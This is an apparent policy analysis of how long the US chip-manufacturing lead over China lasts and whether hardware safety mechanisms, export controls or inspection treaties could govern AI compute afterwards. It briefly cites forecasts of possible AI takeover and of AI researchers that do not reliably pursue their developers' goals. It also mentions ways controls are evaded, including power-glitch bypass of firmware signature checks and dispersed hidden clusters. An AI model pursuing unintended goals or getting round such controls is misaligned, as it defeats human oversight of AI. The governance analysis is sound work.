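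Epoch AI expects the performance ratio between Nvidia's best chip and Huawei's to more than double in a year, but still puts Huawei only three to four years behind until at least 2030. These forecasts are compatible because the ratio equals the factor by which Nvidia's performance grows during the lag. A four-year lag produces a ratio of 17.5 if Nvidia's performance doubles slightly more than once a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei's Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Huawei would then pass a fixed performance threshold four years after Nvidia while remaining far behind Nvidia's newest chips.

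Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. Nvidia's production will be equivalent to about 23 million H100s. SMIC's manufacturing lag explains part of the gap, but Huawei's most immediate problem is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to an AI processor and feed it data. Huawei is using up a stockpile of foreign HBM that it built before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Chinese memory makers are only starting to replace it.

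Whether the production gap between Nvidia and Huawei is widening depends on which memory is counted. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made HBM, Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 but about 100 times as much in 2028, because Chinese HBM production is growing quickly. Under optimistic assumptions, Epoch AI thinks Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be 14 to 20 times what Huawei makes today, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

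That output may already be enough for some purposes. McGuire says the largest data centre operating in late 2025 had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, which do about as many calculations per second as H100s. On paper, Huawei's 2026 production totals three times as much computing, but its software is less mature and many of its chips suit only part of the work of running a model. Still, a country with 4% of its rival's production can have enough to build something that was at the frontier a year earlier.

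China also has more chips than it makes. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, that is about a million chips. If most of them are H100s or better, they provide more computing power than all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. Chinese companies have also rented chips in foreign data centres, which the older rules allowed. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American AI technology, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

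National totals can mislead when the competition is between individual companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that the United States will keep about five times as much computing as China, but points out that the amount going into a single project is what counts. It estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing, OpenAI between 5% and 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. China could narrow the gap between the leading projects by giving one project a large share of its chips. It may also find it easier to power them. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's rapid construction of power plants could help it catch up, although electricity helps only companies that have chips to use it.

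China lags the United States by much less in AI models than in chips, where the gap is three to four years. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, despite the American advantage in total computing, but they fell just short. Chan told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, November 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

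### Better algorithms lower the threshold

Smuggled and rented chips explain some of this difference, and better algorithms explain much of the rest. Better model designs, training methods and data keep reducing the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. In a widely cited 2024 estimate, Anson Ho and colleagues found that the computing language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The rate in 2026 could be quite different, so it is worth checking how much the answer depends on it.

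The next table shows how long a country with no new hardware would need to match the leader's present ability through better algorithms alone. A country whose computing power falls short by a factor of $G$ needs the computing power required for that ability to halve $\log_2 G$ times.

| Computing shortfall | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.54 times | 0.8 years | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
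| 7 times | 1.2 years | 1.9 years | 3.3 years |
| 23.6 times | 1.9 years | 3.0 years | 5.3 years |

At the middle rate, even the 23.6-fold gap that the early 2025 rules created delays the follower in reaching a given ability by only about three years. Improving hardware shortens the delay further. If the follower's chips also double in performance every 1.43 years, it overcomes a sevenfold shortfall in about 15 months instead of 22.

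A country that has to discover the improvements itself would probably face longer delays than these. AI companies publish less than they used to, and some methods save much more computing in very large training runs than in small ones. A follower can avoid some of the work by training its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese labs.

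The leader can copy these methods too, so a company with seven times as much computing power keeps its advantage in the competition to train the best model. The United States can therefore keep its leverage over that competition even as it loses leverage over abilities that models reached last year.

Laws that set a fixed computing threshold run into the same problem. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Ansari points out that the computing used to train frontier models doubles about every six months, so more and more models exceed this threshold. He cites a proposal to raise it to $10^{26}$ and review it regularly. But a higher threshold would also exempt more of the efficient models that reach the same abilities with less computing. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every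 eight months, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today would need only $10^{25}$ in a little over two years.

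## How long would safety hardware depend on the manufacturing lead?

Safety rules built into chips depend on the manufacturing lead until chips with those rules do most of the world's AI computing, and again each time owners replace those chips. If leading chip companies started work now, the chips would be widely deployed between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, according to one widely used estimate. China may have a large supply of its own AI chips by then. A bigger problem for the plan is that very dangerous AI systems would arrive several years before the hardware, according to the latest forecasts of AI progress.

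### Machines that ask for a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful machines refuse any action that doesn't come with a mathematical proof of safety. A program would arrive at a chip with a proof that it meets a written specification, for example that nobody can log in without valid credentials. Secure hardware would check the proof and run the program only if every step was valid.

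The proposal relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding one can require an enormous search. But a checker for MetaMath, a system for writing formal proofs, needs only 300 lines of code, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. People could therefore let an AI they don't trust write the program and the proof, as long as it didn't write the checker.

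Tegmark and Omohundro describe a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make the DNA and spreads the virus with drones. Under their proposal, data-centre GPUs (the processors that run AI) would reject uncertified programs, and the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof before operating. Chip plants would refuse to sell GPUs that lacked the check. The proposal would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then GPUs, the factories that make them and those factories' supply chains.

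A proof only shows that a program meets its specification. It is fairly easy to specify who may log in, but much harder to specify that a program won't help anyone build a weapon. The hardware isn't ready either, since Tegmark and Omohundro list provable tamper detection among the unsolved problems. They also expect that most programs with proofs won't be neural networks, which are too messy inside to verify easily. Today's leading AI models are all neural networks, so a strict version of the rule would stop GPUs from running them. Simpler rules, such as licences that expire, would be less disruptive, but a government would still need the same influence over chipmakers to introduce them.

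### Which fabs would have to take part

Some parts of the proposal need control of only the most advanced fabs, while others need control of nearly all of them.

| Activity to control | Chips it needs | Fabs that would have to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Training the largest AI models | Very large numbers of advanced AI chips | Those of the few companies at 7 nm and below |
| Running a small AI model | The processor in a laptop | Most fabs that make modern processors |
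| Operating drones, DNA synthesisers and factory robots | Controllers that mature nodes can supply | Those of dozens of companies |

Data-centre chips are the most realistic ones to control. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen facilities making chips below 14 nm in 2023. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that a few allied countries could get safety mechanisms into all cutting-edge AI chips. That is still true of the very best chips. But SMIC can now make useful AI chips for Huawei, so a rule covering every useful data-centre chip would also need China's agreement.

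A proof checker is simple enough to run on an old, cheap chip, so any drone or DNA synthesiser could include one. But a chokepoint that covers only frontier chips couldn't stop someone else from selling a controller without the check, because far too many companies make chips at 28 nm and above. Governments would have to regulate the drones and synthesisers themselves.

The boundary between these cases also moves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that people can already run small AI models on a laptop. If such models became dangerous, governments might have to monitor ordinary computers too, and controlling a few advanced fabs would be much less useful.

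### The closing window

Ansari argues that governments have limited time to introduce hardware rules. They can require a safety mechanism in every new AI chip only while a few companies in friendly countries make those chips. As more fabs appear elsewhere, buyers can go to a maker that ignores the requirement. Two other trends make safety hardware less useful even if manufacturing stays concentrated. Better algorithms reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs, and distributed training lets developers combine chips in distant data centres. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents.

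The mechanisms also take years to build and spread. Ansari, using figures from the CNAS report by Aarne, Fist and Withers, allows 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for sufficiently wide deployment. He gives the total as "6 to 8+ years", although the figures add up to 5.5 to 8 years. If development began at the end of 2026, wide deployment would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

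In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, the window closes in about 2032, and hardware rules arrive at about the time the leverage disappears or up to two years later. In his optimistic scenario, it closes in about 2036, and the rules arrive one to four years before then. These dates are assumptions in his scenarios rather than measurements, but they are useful for showing how tight the schedule is.

Ansari's development figure matches the original CNAS report, which estimates that achieving adequate security could take leading firms "as little as 18 months" of technical effort or as long as four years. Development can be that quick because chips already contain much of the necessary technology. iPhones use similar features to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses them to check that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Most of the remaining work is to protect the features from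 an owner who can open the chip. The report's summary gives no deployment time, so the four-year deployment figure rests on Ansari's account of the full report.

The development range may also be too short for the hardest case, chips that can withstand tampering by a state. Forecasting AI Futures' blog post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* cites a figure of four to eight years for such chips from the same CNAS report. An agreement between the United States and China would need that level of security unless each side let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

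### Newer estimates

Aarne's newer paper with Petrie, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), proposes putting a small processor beside each AI chip to monitor the chip's work and enforce rules that authorised parties can update. A sealed enclosure would protect both, and could permanently disable the chip if somebody tried to break in. Petrie and Aarne think chipmakers would need one to four years to add this to all leading designs. Older chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier AI development, according to figures from Epoch AI.

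The table compares the estimates, assuming that serious work starts at the end of 2026.

| Estimate | Development (years) | Deployment (years) | Total (years) | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari, using CNAS | 1.5–4 | 4 | 5.5–8 | Mid-2032 to end of 2034 |
| Petrie and Aarne, built into chips | 1–4 | 2.7–3.9 | 3.7–7.9 | Autumn 2030 to late 2034 |
| Scher and Thiergart, new chips | – | – | 2–5 | End of 2028 to end of 2031 |
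| Scher and Thiergart, added to existing chips | – | – | 1–3 | End of 2027 to end of 2029 |
| Forecasting AI Futures, fully tamper-proof | 3–7 | 3–5 | 6–12 | End of 2032 to end of 2038 |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different levels of security. All of them are judgements by people in the field, and nobody has yet put such a mechanism into a large share of the world's AI chips. Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules, but according to sources that Petrie and Aarne cite, a major architecture change takes three years from design to release. The one-year development figure therefore looks very optimistic for built-in hardware.

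Retrofits are quicker because nobody has to redesign the AI chip. A third party could, for example, replace the component that connects a chip to the network with one that also enforces rules. But an owner could detach an added component more easily than a built-in one, and somebody would have to make sure every chip received it.

Changing the firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip, is faster still. Forecasting AI Futures estimates that basic versions, including licences that expire, could be ready in months. Many chips run only firmware that carries the manufacturer's digital signature, so owners can't simply install their own. However, an attacker with physical access to the chip can sometimes make it accept unauthorised code by disturbing its power supply while it checks the signature.

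All these schedules start when somebody begins serious work, which may not have happened yet. Forecasting AI Futures reports that projects on Petrie and Aarne's design received about $4 million in late 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype, but that none was active by early 2026. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, because AI companies would build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030 and might keep using them afterwards. Built-in hardware will almost certainly miss that target.

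Negotiations would add more time. Forecasting AI Futures allows about a year for governments to draft rules before chip companies put in their full effort. With that year added, even the fastest version of Ansari's schedule ends in mid-2033.

### Will China have enough chips by then?

SMIC already makes AI chips for Huawei, so it is no longer possible to put rules in every new AI chip without China's consent. But Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, so a rule that applied to Nvidia and the other American designers would cover most new AI chips.

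Epoch AI forecasts that, in an optimistic case, Huawei will make at least 14 times as much computing power in 2030 as it does now. China could start volume production with its own EUV machines as early as 2031 or 2032, but some experts doubt that it will have a commercially viable machine within ten years. The optimistic dates fall before or during the deployment period of mid-2032 to late 2034, and the sceptical ones fall after it. We therefore can't say with confidence whether the lead will last long enough.

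A country doesn't need EUV to weaken the rules, because a buyer may accept a worse chip to avoid them. But if China agreed to the same rules, its fabs could build the safety hardware too, and the number of chips they made would matter much less. The United States would then need a way to verify Chinese production instead of leverage over it.

### Old AI chips lose share but keep working

A requirement for new chips leaves old ones ungoverned. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that this is tolerable, because the ungoverned share falls as governed chips enter use. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) cites an analysis finding that the computing power of all Nvidia chips in use doubles every 10 months. If every new chip complies and the old ones keep running, the ungoverned share after $t$ years is

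$$u(t) = 2^{-12t/m}$$

where $m$ is the doubling time in months.

| Years after the requirement begins | Ungoverned share, doubling every 10 months | Ungoverned share, doubling every 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 66% |
| 2 | 19% | 44% |
| 4 | 4% | 19% |

Petrie and Aarne allow 2.7 to 3.9 years for replacement. At the faster rate, 11% of computing would still be ungoverned after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. The replacement period therefore depends on the AI boom continuing. They doubt that growth can continue at this pace after 2030, because data centres would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

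A small share can still be a lot of computing power. In 2026, 1% of Nvidia's production equals about 230,000 H100s, not far below the capacity of the largest data centre of late 2025. Owners wouldn't have to keep the chips together either. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each acting as one cluster of 100,000. Even if that made training 30% more expensive, a government that wanted to break an agreement could afford it.

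If computing power keeps doubling every 10 months, delaying the safety hardware requirement by a year would leave 2.3 times as much ungoverned computing power in place.

Fast replacement would also phase out governed chips quickly. Suppose that in 2036 equally good chips without the rules become plentiful, and all buyers switch to them. If total computing power is still doubling every 10 months, governed chips would make up less than half of it within a year. Safety rules on AI accelerators therefore last only about one replacement cycle longer than the leverage used to impose them. A government that wants the rules to last 20 years would need to get them into a new set of chips about every four years, or five times in all.

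### Cars and industrial machines

Some of the machines in Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal last much longer than AI chips. Suppose that a car lasts roughly 15 years and an industrial machine roughly 25, that owners replace an equal share each year, and that the total number stays constant. The ungoverned share then falls in a straight line, $u(t) = 1 - t/L$, where $L$ is the lifetime.

| Equipment | Assumption | Time until 90% is governed | Date if the rule starts in 2030 |
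|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | Total computing power doubles every 10 months | 2.8 years | Late 2032 |
| AI accelerators | No growth, six-year life | 5.4 years | 2035 |
| Cars | No growth, 15-year life | 13.5 years | 2043 |
| Industrial machines | No growth, 25-year life | 22.5 years | 2052 |

The lifetimes are round numbers, and real machines vary widely. The six-year figure for accelerators is close to the period over which large cloud companies typically spread the cost of their servers. An accelerator can work for longer, but its owner often has reason to replace it because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

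A factory has much less reason to replace a controller that works. Rules for industrial machines would therefore take decades to spread, but the hardware that enforces them could also stay in use for decades. A machine sold with that hardware in 2034 might still be running in 2059, long after the manufacturing lead had ended.

Over that time its owner will need spare parts for electronics that may already have been outdated when the machine was built, as the F-22 fighter's were. For a governed machine, someone would have to keep making replacement controllers that can still check its proofs or licences, and stop other companies from selling compatible controllers without the check. Stopping those sales is hard from the start if the controllers can be made on mature nodes, because so many foundries could make them.

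Hardware security can also weaken over time. Ansari notes that some encryption methods are fixed in the hardware, so if one becomes unsafe, the owner has to replace the hardware. An AI accelerator may be due for replacement by then anyway, but an industrial machine may have another 15 years to run, and a regulator would have to choose between an expensive recall and a lock that no longer works. Updates can fix other flaws, and CNAS proposes a security module that blocks a chip until its owner installs them. But someone has to keep writing those updates for as long as the machine is in use.

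### If dangerous AI arrives first

The estimates so far leave out when the rules would be needed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who all work on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, say a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. AI would reach this level roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

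Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on evidence published shortly before by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%. They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

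| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much AI speeds up staff, by their own reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolating the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating the research speedup from each gain in AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Fitting their full model to METR's estimate | February 2027 |

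Several of the methods use the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The February 2027 date also moves later when Lifland and colleagues include the slower progress of May 2026 in the fit. They published quickly and warned of possible errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

The group's record is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they revised to about 75% in July. Their forecasts also change a lot. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months.

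Other people have shortened their timelines too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. He adds that many people are sceptical.

If the 2027 forecasts are right, China won't have EUV chips in volume when the first dangerous systems appear, so the slow decline of the manufacturing lead hardly matters for those systems. The bigger problem is the slow deployment of safety hardware, since even the fastest retrofit in the estimates above takes until the end of 2027, and rules built into new chips would arrive years too late.

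| When very dangerous AI arrives | Strong safety hardware | China's chip supply | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | Barely started | Small | Slow deployment |
| 2032–35 | Possibly widespread, if work starts now | Uncertain | Both deployment and loss of the lead |
| 2040s | Could have been in place for years | Probably large | Keeping the rules in new chips |

The later years would still matter if a company built a dangerous system early, because others could then build a similar one with less computing each year. A government that got through 2028 safely would still need rules for those later developers, and by then its influence over chipmakers might be shrinking. CNAS points out that governments can put the mechanisms into chips before deciding how to use them. That would save time if a crisis led to an agreement, but only if the chips were already in data centres.

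Forecasting AI Futures predicts that AI might speed up the engineering of safety hardware, while greater international tension could make agreement harder. Faster engineering would also help Chinese toolmakers, so it wouldn't necessarily give governments more time. Both would still face some slow steps, such as the months a wafer takes to go through a fab.

### Is a temporary lead enough?

Some people think worldwide hardware rules may be unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart, whose own report is about international agreements, describe how this could work. If export controls keep the United States ahead and American companies protect their models from theft, the US government could control frontier AI through domestic regulation, at least in the short term. The lead would then only have to last through the most dangerous period.

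One practical advantage of this plan is that several tools for domestic regulation are ready to use, according to Ansari. They include cloud companies' records and software that recognises AI training from a data centre's activity. One such classifier was 95% accurate, but the tests didn't include attempts to fool it. A government that can send inspectors to every large AI company on its territory has much less need for a tamper-proof chip.

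But a lead in chips protects the United States only as far as it produces a lead in AI models, and estimates put Chinese models several months behind. Theft could erase that lead. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. Scher and Thiergart warn that securing models against the most capable states could take many years, so the temporary-lead plan also depends on a safeguard that could be slow to deploy.

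*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, objects to short-term thinking on the grounds that nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive. It also judged that China had enough GPUs to match the leading American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000, but would struggle to do so by 2030, when a single frontier model might need millions. If so, chip controls restrict China least in the next year or two, when supporters of a temporary lead most need them to work.

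The benefit of a lead also depends on how companies use it. A company that is a year ahead can spend that year making its systems safer or building more powerful ones. Lifland and colleagues say companies aren't on track to make a superhuman AI researcher reliably pursue the goals the companies intend. They call for an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowdown, ideally followed by an international agreement. If the agreement included China, both sides would need a way to check each other's chips, including those already running without safety hardware.

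## Which forms of enforcement could outlast that lead?

An agreement that includes China is the best candidate for keeping hardware rules in force after the manufacturing lead ends. Inspectors would then cover new Chinese fabs, which would otherwise offer buyers a way around the rules. The other proposals mostly gain time or limit the damage when the lead ends. No government has yet inspected AI chip production under a treaty, so the best evidence comes from nuclear weapons, where inspections have continued for about four decades since the technology spread.

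### Control over lithography machines

China has taken much longer to copy chipmaking tools than to learn to use them, so control over machines, optics and materials should last longer than control over chips alone. EUV will probably spread most slowly, because a rival has to reproduce both the machine and its network of thousands of specialised suppliers. Ansari rates restrictions on chipmaking equipment as usable now, unlike most on-chip mechanisms.

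The machines China already owns weaken this approach. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) estimates that China's several hundred DUV machines can print millions of high-end logic chips in 2026. It calls for controls on any tool above a set level of performance, a presumption against sales to anyone in China, and limits on servicing. The estimate covers printing capacity. Actual output of AI chips is lower because Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory.

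Tool controls determine who can make chips, but they don't put safety rules into them. To do that, the toolmaking countries would have to supply machines, spare parts and repairs only to fabs that built the rules into their chips. This condition could bind a fab for as long as it depended on foreign engineers.

The objection that controls push China to replace foreign tools sooner is weaker against conditional supply, because a fab that can keep its best machines by following the rules has less reason to switch to worse ones. The Chinese government might still prefer independence. Conditional supply would stop working as a control once China had its own EUV machines in volume, which could happen as early as 2031 or 2032.

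### Inspecting fabs under an agreement

An agreement could outlast the lead because each side would still have an interest in limiting the other's AI development after China caught up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty of this kind. It would ban AI training runs of more than $10^{24}$ operations and require members to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a declared data centre. They would also monitor high-bandwidth memory and key inputs such as EUV machines. A fab would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors couldn't track them.

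The table combines these checks with proposals from *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), and Scher and Thiergart.

| Way to cheat | What inspectors would check |
|---|---|
| A declared fab reports too few chips | Its purchases of materials and everything leaving its gates |
| A declared fab hides extra machines | Building plans, possible secret rooms, and machine parts entering the site |
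| A country builds a secret fab | Satellite images, other intelligence, and sales of chipmaking equipment |
| A fab leaves out the safety hardware | Chip designs and random samples of finished chips |

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors and cameras could be inside fabs in less than a year, while tracking for materials and components would take one to three years to set up. Checking that a finished chip matches its design is harder. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique is enough. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most important chips, and neutral verifiers that rival countries could accept.

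*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six would track chip production, but only three include inspections of chip factories (fabs) and only two restrict exports of fab equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten think a fab making frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to keep secret today. That will change if dangerous AI comes to need fewer or simpler chips, but they expect hidden data centres to become a problem first.

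A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that is usually visible in satellite images. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from outside. Scher and colleagues cite a rate of algorithmic progress that cuts the computing power needed for a task to a third each year. At that rate, a task that takes 10,000 H100s today would take about 120 in four years.

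Inspectors would then struggle to find hidden chips but could still count new ones as they left the fab, which is a strong reason to start monitoring production early. By Koopmanschap and Barten's rough estimate, about a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips already have no traceable owner, and that number could grow every year without monitoring.

A country could also join the agreement, import machines, build up its chip industry and then leave. The draft treaty therefore treats machines more strictly than chips. Members could normally sell each other AI chips, but selling chipmaking equipment would need consensus from the treaty's executive council. The council could also cap annual chip production to prevent stockpiling. These limits would slow a country that planned to leave, but they couldn't take away the fabs and engineers that China already has. Scher and Thiergart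 acknowledge that shared export controls are hard to make robust against a member that later breaks the agreement.

Governments may also refuse to let foreigners into their most valuable factories, though they have accepted something close to such access before. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles. They watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors could weigh vehicles and x-ray some of them, but they couldn't enter the factory. Chips are harder to identify than missiles, so inspectors would probably need to go inside.

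TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, so an agreement would also have to cover Taiwan, which many governments don't recognise as a state. This too has a precedent. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

### Why nuclear inspections outlasted control of the technology

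The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Governments declare what material they have and where it is, and inspectors compare these declarations with what they find. They also check the design of facilities, put seals on containers and use cameras to watch for movements between visits. The agency uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues. In 2024 it carried out over 3,000 checks at more than 1,300 sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

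IAEA inspectors aim to detect within a month if a country diverts a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb (IAEA, 2025).

Most countries could get around controls on centrifuge technology if they wanted to. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly any state can now build a basic gas centrifuge, a 1960s-era machine for enriching uranium, without foreign help. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with few people and resources, and that access to the technology stopped being a constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. The technology needed for a bomb stayed the same while countries' engineering improved. The same happens with chips when a dangerous use needs only a fixed amount of computing.

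Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. It could reach a conclusion about compliance in 175 of them. The other 15 had older agreements for states with very little nuclear material. Kemp concludes that policy may need to focus on why countries want the bomb instead of on the technology. Most governments have decided they are better off without one, and inspections help them show their neighbours that they aren't building one. In return, the treaty promises them access to civilian nuclear technology. We can't tell how much inspections contributed, because many of these countries might never have built a bomb even without them.

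A similar arrangement for AI chips would be harder to maintain, mainly because nearly every government wants advanced AI. A country can run nuclear reactors without building a bomb, but the same AI chips can train medical models and develop cyberweapons. Inspectors would have to count the chips and also judge which uses are dangerous. Ansari points out that chips also give off no radiation that border guards could detect.

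The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, but an AI agreement would have to limit the leaders themselves. The INF Treaty is a closer precedent in that respect, because it bound both superpowers.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues add two practical problems. Inspection rules for chemical weapons have largely worked since 1997, but AI changes so quickly that AI inspection rules would need continuous revision. An inspectorate would also struggle to keep its experts, because IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors earn about \$80,000 to \$130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn \$500,000 to \$3 million.

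Inspections also depend on the host country's consent. Inspectors lost access to Iran's nuclear sites after the attacks on them in June 2025. By November they had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, but the IAEA said restoring full inspections would require more engagement with Iran.

The nuclear precedent suggests a lower standard for safety hardware. IAEA seals show inspectors that somebody has opened a container, though they don't physically stop a government from taking the uranium. Ansari proposes the same standard for chips. A state with a good laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but inspectors might catch it tampering with thousands.

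### Making compliant chips worth choosing

Buyers have less reason to look for another supplier if chips with safety rules come with benefits, such as access to better hardware. More than a dozen countries face US restrictions on buying advanced AI chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that checks on how buyers use their chips could replace some of these restrictions, which would also increase chip companies' sales. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) identify ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. They think governments could introduce these checks within about a year, far sooner than chips that resist tampering by a state.

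Market access loses its value as other suppliers improve, but some benefits of compliant chips could last longer. Hardware that stops an owner from removing a rule can also help protect AI models from theft. A government could also use compliant chips to show rivals that it was keeping an agreement, which would become more useful as more countries joined. A Chinese chipmaker could offer these benefits too.

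Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that verification can't physically prevent a violation. It has to be backed by incentives, such as the threat of ending chip sales, and malicious users are the least likely to respond to them. Incentives can still reduce demand for chips without built-in rules, which would leave fewer suppliers for governments to watch.

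Buyers may also distrust hardware that a foreign government can switch off. In June 2026 the United States ordered the AI company Anthropic to get licences before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Governments and businesses in allied countries lost access without warning. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) advises countries to negotiate guarantees of access and keep alternatives, such as models they can run themselves.

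A similar shutdown of chips would give every customer a reason to support a rival chipmaker. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown might reassure buyers, but Ansari notes that nobody has designed such a system in detail. Chips that only report how their owners use them would probably be easier to sell.

### Review dates and expiry

Governments could treat the manufacturing lead as temporary and set dates for deciding whether to renew, change or drop the rules. Otherwise, law-abiding buyers might still be burdened by restrictions that everyone else avoids. Data-centre chips need replacing about every four years, so reviews at that interval would let governments update the hardware in each new set of chips.

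A review would need reliable data on how many advanced chips rivals make and whether they still depend on foreign tools. A proposed amendment that the US House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would require a report on how many chips each chip designer made in the past year, how many it expected to make in the next, and which foundries it used.

A fixed end date would let rivals wait for the rules to expire and give chipmakers less reason to invest in hardware they may soon not need. The draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting its restrictions only under certain conditions, such as several years of success in making AI systems pursue their developers' goals. Such conditions suit the purpose of the rules better than a date does, but they don't help if governments lose the power to enforce the rules first. A reasonable compromise would be to renew the rules by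 default and decide in advance how much rival production would force a change of approach.

### Should the United States spend its lead or hold it?

While China still needs better chips, the United States could offer them in return for inspections. Or it could keep its controls and try to stay ahead until the most dangerous period has passed.

A made-up example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that the dangerous period lasts ten years, and that the lead would let the United States keep AI safe for the first six. An agreement that works would cover all ten. If a failed agreement gave no protection at all, the United States should try for one only if its chance of success was above 60%. But if failure still left four years of the lead, the expected number of safe years would be

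$$10p + 4(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the chance of success. This exceeds six when $p$ is above one in three. The United States can therefore take a bigger risk on an agreement if it offers things that it can later withhold. Chips are a better offer than chipmaking machines for this reason, because chips need replacing within a few years, while a machine can produce new ones for much longer.

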